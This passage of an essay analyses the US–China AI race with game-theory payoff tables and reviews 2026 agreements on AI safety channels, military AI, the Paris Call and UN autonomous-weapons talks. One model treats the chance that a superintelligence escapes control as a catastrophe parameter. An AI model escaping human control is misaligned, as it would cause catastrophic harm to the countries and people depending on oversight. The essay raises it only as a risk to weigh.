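| Only the first accelerates | 74, 26 | 54, 6 |
| Both accelerate | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |

With a cost of 10, a country that accelerates alone gains 14. With a cost of 30, it loses 6, so neither country would gain by breaking an agreement to be careful. But in both cases, a country that expects the other to accelerate does better by accelerating too.

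Another model appears in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher. Here the countries can choose not to build superintelligence at all, in which case nothing changes and both get 0. If one builds it, that country gains W and the other loses the same amount, unless the AI escapes control, which has probability q and costs both of them D. If both build, each is equally likely to win. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is less than 0 when

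q > W/(W + D).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is 10 percent. The payoffs below use W = 100 and D = 900.

| Choices | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the first builds | 50, −140 | −100, −260 |
| Both build | −45, −45 | −180, −180 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at 5 percent and a stag hunt at 20 percent. Despite their titles, the two works use largely the same logic. In each model, the countries can be playing either game, depending on beliefs about the danger and the prize.

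The two models differ on whether the fear of losing matters. In the RAND model, a careful rival may still get AGI first, so the worse it is to come second, the more tempting it is to accelerate. In the essay's model, a rival that keeps its promise builds nothing, so the other side has no reason to fear losing to it. A complete halt might therefore be easier to sustain than a promise to be careful if both sides could check it, although both would have to give up more.

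The game can also be a deadlock. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth −40, and the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent. Winning and losing average 30, so after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, each side expects about 11 from racing and 0 from stopping. Both would turn down a halt even if inspectors could verify it perfectly.

Both models assume that the countries judge the danger alike. If they don't, one government that thinks the risk is low can start a race. In the second table, if one government puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, the first will build whatever the other does. The second would prefer that neither built, but if it expects the first to build, it does better by building too (−180 instead of −260).

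Abraham and colleagues also consider what happens when the countries choose again each year until AGI arrives. If one cheats, both accelerate from then on. In the example with a cost of 10, suppose that in each year without AGI a country earns 3 if both are careful, 2 if both accelerate and 5 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, keeping the agreement is worth 87 and cheating about 73. If the chance is 50 percent, keeping it is worth 63 and cheating 65.5. The threat of punishment deters cheating only if there is likely to be time to carry it out, so an agreement becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Each side must also be able to notice when the other cheats.

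### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the two sides had not made clear which incidents they would use the channel for. They may not have agreed on a name for the technology either. The White House announced that both would now call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese state news agency Xinhua called it artificial intelligence in its report, *Urgent* (2026).

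CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. A safety channel avoids most of the structural obstacles because it requires little of either side, gives no access to secret systems, and benefits both sides if it prevents an accident from being mistaken for an attack. But it relies on governments to report their own embarrassing failures.

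On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons.

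The Shenzhen agreement covers much more but would be very hard to verify. An observer who sees a drone attack can't tell whether an officer or software chose the target. "Involved" could also mean anything from approving every strike to switching the system on. The two leaders could agree on the principle partly because it does not require either of them to prove anything.

The United States and China have not agreed to limit how powerful AI becomes, and on the American side this seems to be mainly because of unwillingness. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

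Trump's remark about the lead could fit either a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. He might accept a limit that also bound China but refuse one that bound only the United States, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But if he sees little danger in AI, he has little to gain even from a limit on both countries, which would fit a deadlock. Xi's statement is cheap talk, and a government behind in the race would have reason to favour restraint whether or not it feared AI. A detailed offer of mutual limits with inspections would reveal more about both governments, but the published results of the talks mention no such offer.

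### Paris, Geneva and the United Nations

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

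The promises are so loose that any of the others could have signed without revealing much, so fear of inspection can hardly explain why they stayed away. They were unwilling to sign this text but did not necessarily oppose its contents. Google DeepMind's Hassabis had already proposed mandatory testing under an American body, and Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange testing methods. Some of the absentees may prefer a forum where they have more influence.

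Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, but that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process to develop a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

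In this case it is harder to tell whether states are unwilling to agree or unable to. Vaynman and Volpe note that autonomous attack drones are already difficult to distinguish from peaceful ones, so a government that expected others to cheat might sensibly refuse to bind itself. But the difficulty of inspecting drones does not explain why the United States wanted five years to write non-binding rules. It seems to want, at least partly, to stay free to develop these weapons. One way to find out would be to propose a binding rule on something inspectors could check and see whether the objections remained.

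Two days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot compel any country to negotiate. If the United States or China declines to take part, or accepts a framework only without oversight, it may give the same public reasons whether it fears spying or wants to stay free to race. Its response to a less intrusive form of oversight, such as inspectors who report only whether a country has complied, would be better evidence of its motive.
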